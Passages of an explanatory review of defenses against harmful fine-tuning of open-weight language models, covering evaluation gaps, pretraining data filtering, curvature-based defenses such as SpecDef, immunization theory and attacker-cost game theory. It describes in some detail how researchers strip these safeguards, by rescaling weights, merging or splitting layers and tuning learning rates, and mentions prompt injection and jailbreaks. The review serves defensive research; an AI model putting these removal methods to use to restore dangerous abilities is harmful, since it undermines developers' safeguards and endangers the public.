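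A defense that fails against a standard attack has failed at that budget, since a better attack could only make the result worse, but one that survives might still fail against an attack built for it. Zloczower's group deliberately changed only the length of training, so that no one could blame the failures they found on a stronger or specially designed attack. That makes their negative results convincing, but it also means that VAA on Zephyr, the one clear survivor, has not been tested against an attacker who studied it.

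### Why designers' tests fall short

The best-documented cause is the number of possible attacks. TAR's revised biology tests used four optimizers, three learning rates, three schedules, three batch sizes, four sources of data, and either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Combining every option would give

4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 864 attacks,

or 2,592 runs with three random seeds each. Tamirisa's group ran 26 attacks, or 78 runs, and most of the attacks differed from a standard one in only one or two respects. Even the full set would have missed the schedule that Qi's group used, because it wasn't one of the three. Casper's group calls exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and says that no one yet knows which attacks are necessary and which are redundant.

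Cost has limited the outside tests too. Zloczower's group used one random seed per run, and Hossain's group measured general ability with a sample of 560 questions. But cost can't explain every missed failure. Running the same attack five times would have been affordable in the original tests of RepNoise and TAR. Those tests hid the variation that should have prompted repeat runs, because RepNoise's used a fixed data order and TAR's had a software fault.

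Papers also lack shared measures. Hossain's group checked the papers on TAR, Vaccine, representation rerouting and latent adversarial training for six common benchmarks, and found that none appeared in more than one of the four. Russinovich adds that researchers rarely report whether a model's step-by-step reasoning mode was on during an attack, although the mode changes the results.

Defenses are also easier to re-test when their designers publish the defended models. Qi's group could attack the designers' own RepNoise and TAR models. Zloczower's group had to build all their defended models, including versions of VAA and CTRAP, whose public code had no declared license. They did not release these models, so anyone who wants to attack them has to build them again. When a rebuilt defense fails, its designers can say it was rebuilt incorrectly. These obstacles are well documented, but no one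 has counted how many re-tests they have prevented.

Publication incentives may also play a role, though this is more speculative. A new defense that works is probably easier to publish than one that fails, and a re-test may earn researchers less credit than a new method. The earlier estimate that one paper re-evaluated image defenses for every ten that proposed new ones fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Openness may also put researchers at a disadvantage, since those who make vaguer claims and release nothing are harder to refute. Qi's group chose RepNoise and TAR partly because both papers defined their attackers clearly and specified what would count as failure.

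### The same problem with jailbreaks and prompt injection

Defenses against jailbreaks have a similar record, as do defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Zloczower's group writes that researchers often test these defenses on fixed sets of prompts or with general search methods not tuned to the defense. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which found that stronger adaptive attacks got past defenses that had looked robust.

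Nasr and Carlini also worked on the re-test of RepNoise and TAR, so the two findings come from overlapping groups. The comparison still helps explain why designers don't build attacks for their own defenses. Weak tests are common in both fields, even though trying another prompt usually takes far less computing than another training run, so the computing required is unlikely to be the main reason. Habit, incentives and the difficulty of attacking one's own idea seem more likely, though the comparison doesn't show which matters most.

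### Can AI systems do the testing?

Software already automates part of the work. With Hossain's toolkit, a researcher supplies a model and a list of attacks, and one script runs the attacks, measures the results and uses them to choose the next settings. The toolkit makes a wide search practical for people who didn't design the defense, but researchers still have to work out why a defense resists an attack and invent new attacks.

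AI models may be able to do that part. Qi's group cites a 2023 paper by Carlini, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, in which a language model helped break an image defense. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others, tests whether AI agents can break published image defenses without human help. The agents did much better on simplified, exercise-like defenses than on researchers' original code. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

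It also doesn't show how well agents would attack tamper-resistant models. To test each idea, an agent would need to do at least one training run, then check that the altered model was both harmful and still capable. But both checks can run automatically, so the task suits an agent that can keep trying. If agents become good at it, attackers will have them too, and a defense that survives only because no expert has studied it will lose that protection.

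### Better tests

Designers can fix the rules before they see the results, and TAR's experiments show why this matters. The undefended model scored 67.3 percent on general knowledge. With a weaker setting of the defense, the model scored 62.5 percent on general knowledge before attack and 39.9 percent on dangerous biology afterward. With the stronger setting that the designers chose, the scores were 54.7 and 35.2 percent. A rule that allowed a loss of at most five points on general knowledge would have selected the weaker setting, and the headline result would have been less impressive.

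Russinovich's Fool's Gold study did fix such rules. It set its criteria for success in advance and froze the training method and test questions before applying them to a newly released model. Each attack also had to pass a check that it worked before anyone looked at how well the defense had done. Such rules prevent a designer from changing the test to suit the results, but they can't make up for leaving out an attack that no one thought of.

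A cost curve would replace the single test budget. It shows harmfulness and general ability as training continues, as in Zloczower's experiments. From such curves a tester can read

T(h, c) = the fewest steps after which any tested attack reaches harmfulness h while keeping ability at least c.

Suppose three attacks reach the chosen level of harmfulness after 40, 300 and 2,000 steps, but the fastest one ruins the model and so doesn't count. T is then 300. Averaging all three would give 780, more than doubling the apparent protection. Rosati's group defined resistance similarly, as the minimum number of steps to a successful attack, but its main results are scores after fixed amounts of data. Cost curves can also overstate protection. Zloczower's group took its early measurements partway through a schedule planned for a long run, so an attacker who planned a short run might succeed sooner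 than the curve suggests.

Each curve needs an undefended model under the same attack for comparison. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the defense worked or the attack was weak. Measuring the model's ability is just as important, because a harmfulness score alone can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Rosati's group trained a network with random weights on 10,000 harmful examples, and its harmfulness score reached as high as 0.86, above the 0.74 of an attacked Llama 2, though it had only learned to imitate harmful text.

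Publishing defended models would let outsiders attack the same weights that the designers tested. This is risky for a model with dangerous abilities, because the weights can't be recalled if the defense fails. Designers can avoid most of that risk by first publishing a defended version of a small model whose undefended version is already public.

Narrower claims would make defenses easier to test. Qi's group asks designers to state which changes to the weights a defense is meant to withstand, to test thoroughly within that limit, and to report the worst result as well as the average. A defense that stops ordinary users from weakening refusals by accident would be useful, and its designers could test that claim without anticipating everything a determined attacker might do.

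## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of training last longer?

In most tests so far, language models trained without texts on a dangerous subject have withstood more fine-tuning than models trained to suppress their knowledge of it. The size of the advantage depends heavily on what researchers measure, and an attacker who has the missing texts can still add the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on them.

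### Filtering the training data

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the subjects that WMDP's biology questions cover.

Their filter has two stages. The first uses a list of key terms that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on those subjects, and keeps any training document with fewer than two of these terms. This quick search cleared about 92 percent of the training documents. In the second stage, a small classifier checks whether each remaining document is really about the dangerous subjects, so that a harmless paper isn't removed for mentioning pathogens twice.

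The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document the word search flags. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training data and 9.36 percent in the final phase, when a model trains on a smaller amount of more specialized text. The weak version uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 percent. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so those with filtered data repeated a little text to replace what was removed. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

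O'Brien and colleagues found that WMDP is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a second test, in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking (the representation rerouting mentioned earlier). The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

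### Ten thousand steps of tampering

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Some runs changed all the weights and others used LoRA. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than those with circuit breaking, and the team reported a more than tenfold improvement over defenses added after training. They left TAR out of the comparison because it takes a lot of computation and damages the model.

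Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped it resist both attacks on its activations and prompts that contained worked examples, and may have slightly improved its resistance to fine-tuning.

The team also tried mixing documents containing false biology into the final training phase, expecting this to make the model harder to correct. This failed, and fine-tuning on the documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect the fake texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

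The resistance is large compared with earlier defenses but, as the researchers acknowledge, still modest. The attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. The models were also weak, because the team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on the standard WMDP biology test. And the attack used the same documents that had supplied the filter's key terms, so the result doesn't show how well filtering works when an attacker wants something the developer's list missed.

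### Absent and suppressed knowledge

The earlier tests of unlearning showed that suppressed knowledge is still in the weights. A single change can therefore release many facts at once, including some that aren't in the attacker's data.

If the knowledge is absent, the attacker has to supply it. Suppose a subject consists of 5,000 separate facts and the attacker has texts covering 500. Fine-tuning on those texts might bring back nearly all 5,000 in a model that learned them but suppresses them. In a filtered model, it should teach only those 500 and whatever the model can infer from them. The Wikipedia result fits this account, since harmless text contains none of the missing facts.

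Knowledge is rarely completely absent, because filters miss documents and models can sometimes work out a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Models also learn concepts from permitted biology that make the missing facts easier to learn. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a simple model that contains no information about a task but learns it in one training step, because it already has the features it needs. The absence of knowledge makes slow relearning more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

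### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, as it might be after a web search. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held once the researchers also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is true for questions with one-line answers, but a capable model might also help by combining many documents that a novice couldn't follow.

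Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behavior. Two other groups filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien's team attacked models from one of these projects, filtering didn't consistently make them harder to fine-tune. The team tentatively suggests that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. Developers therefore still need to train a filtered model to refuse, and fine-tuning can still remove those refusals.

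Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology. A developer can drop most of a specialized branch of virology and still have a useful model. But attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge to find flaws in a program, and both depend on ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. They also report that filtering has worked for whole fields of science or engineering but not for some narrower scientific topics.

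### Why filtering seemed to fail in gpt-oss

OpenAI screened the training data for gpt-oss with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To check whether this had any effect, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

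Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains. They add that attackers may not gain much from training gpt-oss on more biology either, since twice as much made little difference to o4-mini. Casper and colleagues describe the filtering as ineffective and suggest that the details of filtering may matter a great deal.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed too little. Textbooks, papers and websites repeat the same facts. If 20 documents contain a fact and a developer deletes half of all documents at random, the chance that all 20 disappear is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove every relevant document, even if that meant losing many harmless ones. The comparison with o4-mini also mainly tests the effect of halving the biology datasets, not the effect of the GPT-4o filters, and the two models may differ in other ways. The result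 is therefore weak evidence against thorough filtering, but it does show that a developer can filter some of the data and get no measurable benefit.

### Filtering in other models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to have dangerous abilities. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in the training data and replaced each one with a placeholder, instead of removing whole documents.

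On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. Both effects grew with model size. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* found for document filtering over other defenses.

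The token-filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite a common worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. After the same refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

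*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports much weaker protection from document filtering. Its filter removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20 percent of all tokens. Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the filtered model, which had about 1 billion parameters, on medical papers. After 100,000 tokens, about 1/3,000 of what O'Brien's team used, its loss on such papers had fallen to that of an unfiltered model.

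Much of the difference probably comes from what was measured. A model's loss on medical papers can fall as soon as it learns their vocabulary and style, but to answer hard questions it has to learn the facts. The models also differed in size and training. Still, the result shows that the claim that filtering resists 300 million tokens of fine-tuning holds only for a particular model and test.

Glarou and Jaggi also combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to reach the same point, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The smallest model needed only three times as many. Compared with filtering alone, the method slightly worsened the largest model's results on biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

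Filtering has also failed in models trained on biological data instead of ordinary language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left out proteins from viruses. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the gap on viral proteins grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. This took three to six times as much computing for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 650-million-parameter one, but the amount was still small. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also concludes that attackers may be able to recover filtered abilities, either by fine-tuning or by reading them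 out of the model's activations.

The table compares these first-party tests. The amounts in the last column aren't interchangeable, because each study set a different target.

| Study | Largest model | What the filter removed | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents on hazardous biology | Answers to WMDP questions | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
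| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical tokens | Loss on medical papers | 13 times as much as for RMU |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million tokens, or 2.09 million with suppression |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Performance on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

No one appears to have repeated the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on a larger language model. Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Roland and colleagues, who also found that filtering lowers performance more as language models grow, in tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters. Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

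### An outside attack on the filtered models

O'Brien's team released its models, so other researchers could attack them. Domenic Rosati, who had led the work on RepNoise, did so with colleagues in the 2026 paper mentioned above. They suspected that the filtered models' resistance came partly from the scale of certain weights, not just from missing knowledge.

Some weights in a language model act only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every answer the same, though it can change how fast the model learns. Suppose the model's output is a × b. A small training step of size η raises the output by about η(a² + b²). The output is 6 whether a = 2 and b = 3 or a = 6 and b = 1, but the step adds about 13η in the first case and 37η in the second.

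Rosati and colleagues rescaled weights in this way, then trained the models on some of the WMDP biology questions and tested them on others. The results are averages of three runs after 293 training steps.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

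Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions and more than half of it on the new ones. It also made an unfiltered model that still had all its knowledge look more resistant than a filtered one. The paper's introduction calls the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* an artifact of how the weights are scaled.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. It ran for 293 steps instead of 10,000 and trained on test questions instead of scientific texts. A six-point gap remained on new questions, but with only three runs it could be due to chance. The main comparison also compares a filtered model rescaled to learn faster with an unfiltered one at its original scale, although an attacker could choose the best scale for either. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this attack budget. Their result does show that a slow attack doesn't prove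 knowledge is missing, and that the original tests left out an easy way to speed up the attack.

### A race to acquire data

An attacker needs the missing material as well as a training method to restore dangerous knowledge to a well-filtered model. Most other defenses leave the knowledge in the model, so the attacker only has to find a training method that uncovers it. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the material to become the main obstacle, because anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands. They note that WMDP's questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. But no one has measured how good an attacker's data has to be.

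How much leaving out knowledge hinders an attacker depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues observe that most of the relevant protein data is already public, and suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to the models. Such controls could work for new laboratory results that few people hold, but would do little for knowledge spread across thousands of published papers.

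Attackers may be able to generate the texts with another model instead of collecting them. In the 2023 attack on GPT-4, an altered copy of Llama 2 wrote the training answers, and an unfiltered model could probably write training texts for a filtered one. Filtering a model therefore protects less if attackers can download an unfiltered model with comparable knowledge.

The developer also has to choose the filter before the most expensive part of training, and may have to repeat that training if the filter missed something. Even so, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from the companies Concordia AI and Z.AI (which publishes open-weight models), calls filtering one of the most durable defenses available. It recommends combining filtering with other protections. However, once one attacker has gathered the data and retrained a filtered model, they can share it, and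 others can use it without the data.

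## Can mathematics guarantee that removing a safeguard stays expensive?

No one has proved that removing a safeguard from an open-weight model must stay expensive. The published theorems cover simplified models or particular ways of training, and one of them shows how an informed attacker can undo a whole class of defenses. Still, the theorems help explain why a defense can work in one test and fail in another.

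### Curvature and the length of an attack

Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on the attacker's loss in many small steps:

θ_new = θ − η∇ℒ(θ)

The learning rate η sets how far each step goes for a given gradient, or slope. Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The smoothness constant L is an upper bound on curvature, so moving the weights a distance d changes the gradient by at most L × d.

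High curvature forces the attacker to take small steps. Suppose the loss is 50x² + 0.5y², which has curvature 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. If the learning rate η is above 2/100, each step overshoots the minimum in x by more than the last, and training diverges. If η is 1/100, x reaches its minimum in one step, but y shrinks by only 1 percent per step and takes about 458 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the curvature in x were 10,000, η would need to be a hundred times smaller, and y would take about 46,000 steps. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is called the condition number, κ.

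A defender might therefore try to raise L. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from a standard bound. With η = 1/L, gradient descent brings the size of the gradient below ε within

k = (L × D / ε)² steps,

where D is the distance from the released weights to a point where the loss is level. If the loss is bowl-shaped (convex), a faster method with momentum gets within ε of the lowest loss in about √(2LD²/ε) steps. Making L a hundred times larger multiplies the first figure by 10,000 and the second by 10.

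Both formulas give an upper limit on the steps an attack needs, but a defender needs a minimum. An attack that is certain to finish within a million steps might finish in fifty. The momentum formula is the best possible only in the sense that some losses with that L are that slow to minimize, and a particular model's loss may not be one of them.

### Crossing a flat stretch

The defender could instead make the harmful loss flat around the released weights, so the attacker has little slope to follow. Zloczower and colleagues sketch this as one way an anchoring defense might work, where the loss stays nearly flat for a stretch and then drops steeply.

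Suppose the slope is 0.01 for a distance of 1 and steep after that. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so crossing takes about 1,000 steps. At a learning rate of 1, it takes about 100. The delay therefore depends on the learning rate, which the attacker chooses. The attacker can also lower the rate again on reaching the steep part, where large steps might ruin the model. Adam, a common optimizer, weakens the defense further because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. On a constant slope, each step is about as long as the learning rate, however gentle the slope is, so at a rate of 0.1 Adam would cross in about ten steps.

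Real defenses show a similar pattern. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B to recover biology knowledge at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model defended with TAR still scored only 31 percent on the WMDP questions after 510 steps. At the next rate up, it passed 60 percent after an average of 126 steps, compared with 30 steps for the undefended model. TAR slowed the attack, but a test at the lowest rate alone would have suggested that TAR stopped it.

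### Making a model too steep to train

Rosati and colleagues' own method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), raises curvature. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts, called singular values, form the matrix's spectrum. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in selected layers by a factor α, then adds a layer next to each one to cancel the change. Like the rescaling of the filtered models described earlier, this leaves the model's answers the same but changes how it trains, here so much that training can break down.

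For example, a model might have a single weight that multiplies its input by 2. The defender replaces this weight with two, 2,000 and 0.001, whose product is still 2. The attacker then takes one training step on an input of 1, with a learning rate of η = 0.0001 and a loss that rises by 1 for each unit of output. This step would have lowered the original weight by 0.0001. In the altered model, the gradient for the second weight is 2,000, so the step lowers that weight by 0.2, from 0.001 to −0.199, and the output falls from 2 to about −398. In a large model, a learning rate low enough to prevent this would barely change the other weights.

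For a full network, Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature is at least

σ_A × σ_B × σ_C × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂.

Here σ_B is the largest singular value of the chosen weight matrix. σ_A and σ_C come from the other layers and the data, and the cosines measure how well the directions of these parts line up. As long as none of the other factors is zero, the defender can make the curvature as large as they like by raising σ_B.

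The proof covers only curvature, and the evidence that training then fails comes from experiments. With α at 10,000, every attempt to restore biology knowledge to an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B broke the model, at all five learning rates. Before any attack, the defense changed scores on general tests by no more than about one point. Protecting refusals required a larger α. Some runs at 10,000 still produced a harmful model, and every run broke down only at 1 million. Optimizers designed to handle curvature also failed once α was large enough.

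SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might restrict the effect to particular kinds of data, but they haven't shown how.

### What an informed attacker can undo

The simplest way to undo SpecDef is to merge each altered layer with the added layer that cancels the change, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method insecure. A defender might manage to hide the added layers, so the paper's main theorem concerns a way to undo the defense without finding them.

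Suppose the network has n layers and the largest singular value in any layer is M. The attacker can spread each large singular value over k layers by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers. This lowers the largest singular value to M^(1/k) without changing the model's answers. If M is 1 million and k is 3, the largest singular value falls to 100.

If training works whenever singular values are at most r, the attacker needs

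k = ln M / ln r.

With r = 100, k is 3 when M is 1 million and 6 when M is 1 trillion. So if the defender makes the stretch a million times larger, the attacker's model only about doubles in size.

A companion theorem extends this beyond SpecDef. It assumes that inputs are limited in size and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't greatly amplify signals. Under those conditions, only the weights can make curvature grow without limit, so any defense that relies on unlimited curvature can be countered in the same way.

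The remedy also worked in practice. On Llama 3.1 8B with one altered layer, the attacker had to add one layer when α was 100,000, two when it was 1 million and three when it was 1 billion. The model then scored above 60 percent on the biology questions within 30 to 130 training steps. When Rosati and colleagues altered every layer of a 360-million-parameter model, the attacker had to make it about 4, 6 or 10 times larger, depending on α. In one case it grew from 876 million parameters, including the defender's added layers, to 4.99 billion, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A hundred steps would still take less than 13 minutes. With a very large model, the extra memory might put the attack beyond people with little hardware.

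The theorem gives an amount of effort that is enough for the attacker to succeed, but an attack that takes less may exist, as merging the layers shows. Rosati and colleagues conclude that this kind of slowing can't provide security guarantees. The proof supports that conclusion for defenses that raise curvature through the weights, but it doesn't show that every defense must fail.

### Why earlier defenses slow training

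Earlier defenses don't appear to work by raising L. Rosati and colleagues compared the weight spectra of several defended models, including RepNoise, RMU and TAR, with the original Llama 3 8B and found no meaningful difference. Their best explanation is that these defenses make the loss flat in the directions harmful training would follow.

One test of the flatness explanation used a mild form of SpecDef as an attack, sharpening the curvature without making training break down. The model defended with RepNoise had reached only 46 percent on the biology questions after 510 steps, but after this change it passed 60 percent in an average of 26 steps. The model defended with TAR was more resistant, averaging 51 percent, and at least one run broke it. The undefended model also learned faster, needing 20 steps instead of 100, so part of the effect is a general speed-up like that from a higher learning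 rate. The results fit the explanation but don't prove it.

By contrast, the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* stayed below 50 percent for 510 steps at one learning rate, but averaging the gradient over more examples brought it above 60 percent in about 200 steps. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients may account for part of its resistance, in addition to the missing knowledge.

### Model immunization

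Other researchers have tried to define a successful defense mathematically. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) requires an "immunized" model to resist harmful training, keep its ordinary performance, extend its resistance to harmful data the defender didn't use, and remain trainable on harmless tasks. Resistance is strong if harmfulness always stays below a set threshold, and weak if harmfulness can eventually cross it. The theorems about slow training concern only weak resistance.

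*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines immunization precisely for a very simple case. The released model turns inputs into features by a linear formula, and the attacker trains only a linear layer on top. The model counts as immunized if its features make κ much higher for the harmful task than it would be without them, they don't raise κ for the original task, and the model still does the original task well.

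Their analysis also shows that no choice of features can make one task harder and the other easier if the harmful and harmless data vary most in exactly the same directions, in the same order. In an experiment with house-price data, where the two tasks differed enough, their method raised κ nineteenfold for the task they labeled harmful and lowered it by about the same factor for the other.

The definition assumes that the attacker uses gradient descent. But an attacker can solve a linear problem with 79 inputs, like the one in the house-price experiment, without gradient descent by calculating the solution directly. The attacker could also retrain the features. Zheng and colleagues found that their method also slowed the training of deep image classifiers, but the theorems don't cover those networks.

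Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that a high κ doesn't guarantee slow training, because the usual bound is only a ceiling. They prove a floor on how much of the harmful loss remains after t steps. In outline,

remaining loss ≥ a × starting loss − c × (weighted sum of squared gradients along the way),

with loss measured above its minimum. The factor a stays close to 1 for longer when κ is large, and c generally grows with the learning rate. The floor is high only if κ is large and the gradients stay small throughout the attack.

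This is closer to what a defender needs, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss. On such a loss, the slope never gets steeper on the way down, so a defender would only need to make it gentle at release. The toy example violates that assumption because its loss has a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop, and a real network's loss can violate it too.

Their defense, BECON, flattens the harmful loss and raises an estimate of κ. They attacked it on Llama 2 7B with purely harmful data. The table shows the percentage of answers that a moderation model rated harmful.

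| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON held up best at first, but after 100 passes all three were about equally harmful. With the shortest training, a fivefold increase in the learning rate raised BECON's harmfulness from 1 to 34 percent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

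### A bound on accidental damage

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a result from the opposite side: how much safety a model must lose during harmless fine-tuning. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions among the weights, that fine-tuning starts out almost at right angles to these directions, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends its path toward them. Early in training, the loss of safety grows at least in proportion to

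λγ²t⁴,

where t is training time, λ is how sensitive those directions are and γ is how strongly the path bends. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies this minimum damage by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure.

The theorem guarantees the damage, which the researchers call "structurally inevitable," only when its three conditions hold, and only for an initial period of unspecified length. Their experiments supported the first condition. Measuring the bending directly took too much computing, so no one knows how often ordinary fine-tuning meets all three.

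### No certificate for fine-tuning

No published result gives an open-weight language model a certificate like the one randomized smoothing gives image classifiers, which guarantees that no attack within a stated distance will succeed. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) studies how well safety training holds up when noise or lower precision slightly changes the weights, but these changes are much more limited than those made by fine-tuning.

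A simple calculation shows what is missing. Suppose a defender could prove that every model within distance ρ of the released weights is safe, and that the attacker's gradient is never larger than G in that region. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights by at most ηG, so leaving the region takes at least

T = ρ / (ηG) steps.

This is a true minimum, and with ρ = 1, G = 0.01 and η = 0.1 it gives the 1,000 steps of the toy example. But the attacker sets η, and a larger η lowers the minimum. The attacker can also change G by choosing different data or a different objective. The minimum doesn't limit direct edits to the weights, which don't use gradient steps and which Kuo and colleagues showed can defeat defended models.

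The image certificate also depends on the defender running the noisy vote, but an attacker who downloads the model runs it on their own machine and can skip the vote. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future guarantees may have to come from encryption, specially compiled models or hardware that verifies what it is running. Those approaches would probably limit what users can do with the weights, so a model protected this way might no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

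## What would a stable outcome look like?

The contest could settle even if attackers can still remove every safeguard. An outcome is stable when neither the developer nor the attackers would do better by changing strategy, which game theorists call an equilibrium. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) cites research suggesting that people can reach an equilibrium by trial and error, without calculating it in advance.

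### The developer moves first

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and attackers then study them and respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game and solve it backward. They work out the attacker's best reply to each safeguard the developer could ship, then choose the safeguard that leaves the developer best off after that reply. If the attacker has several equally good replies, a cautious developer plans for the most damaging one. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) calls this approach "pessimistic".

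Moving first can be an advantage. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in a payoff table, where each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower picks c | Follower picks d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader picks b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader picks a, which gives it more than b whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and picks c, so each gets 1. But if the leader visibly commits to b, the follower picks d and the leader gets 2. The leader might want to switch to a for a payoff of 3, but the follower would notice and move to c, leaving the leader with 1. So in this kind of game, the leader gains from a change only if it is still better off after the follower responds.

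The leader can do better still, averaging 2.5, by committing to a coin toss between a and b. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on this idea to decide where to set up checkpoints. A developer can't keep attackers guessing this way, because attackers can inspect the exact file it released.

*Vulnerability and Defence* (2025) lists the conditions for a simple sequential game: the players move in turn, each sees the earlier moves, and everyone knows what each outcome is worth to everyone else. The release of an open-weight model meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the developer doesn't know who will download the model or what they would gain from altering it. The game is therefore useful for working out how each side would respond to the other, but it can't be used to identify the best safeguard.

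### When tampering pays

Let V be what an altered model is worth to an attacker, C_T the full cost of making one, and C_N the cost of the next-best way to get equally useful help. Tampering pays only if

C_T < V and C_T < C_N.

Suppose the altered model is worth $5,000 to an attacker and the next-best route costs $500. If tampering costs $50, the attacker tampers. If a defense raises that cost to $600, the attacker takes the other route and pays $500, ten times as much as before. Raising the cost of tampering further, even to $6,000, has no effect on this attacker, because the other route still costs $500.

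If the two routes give help of different quality, the attacker compares each route's value minus its cost. Suppose the other route still costs $500 but gives help worth only $3,000, for a net gain of $2,500. Tampering is then the better choice unless it costs more than $2,500. A model therefore needs more resistance to tampering the further it is ahead of the alternatives.

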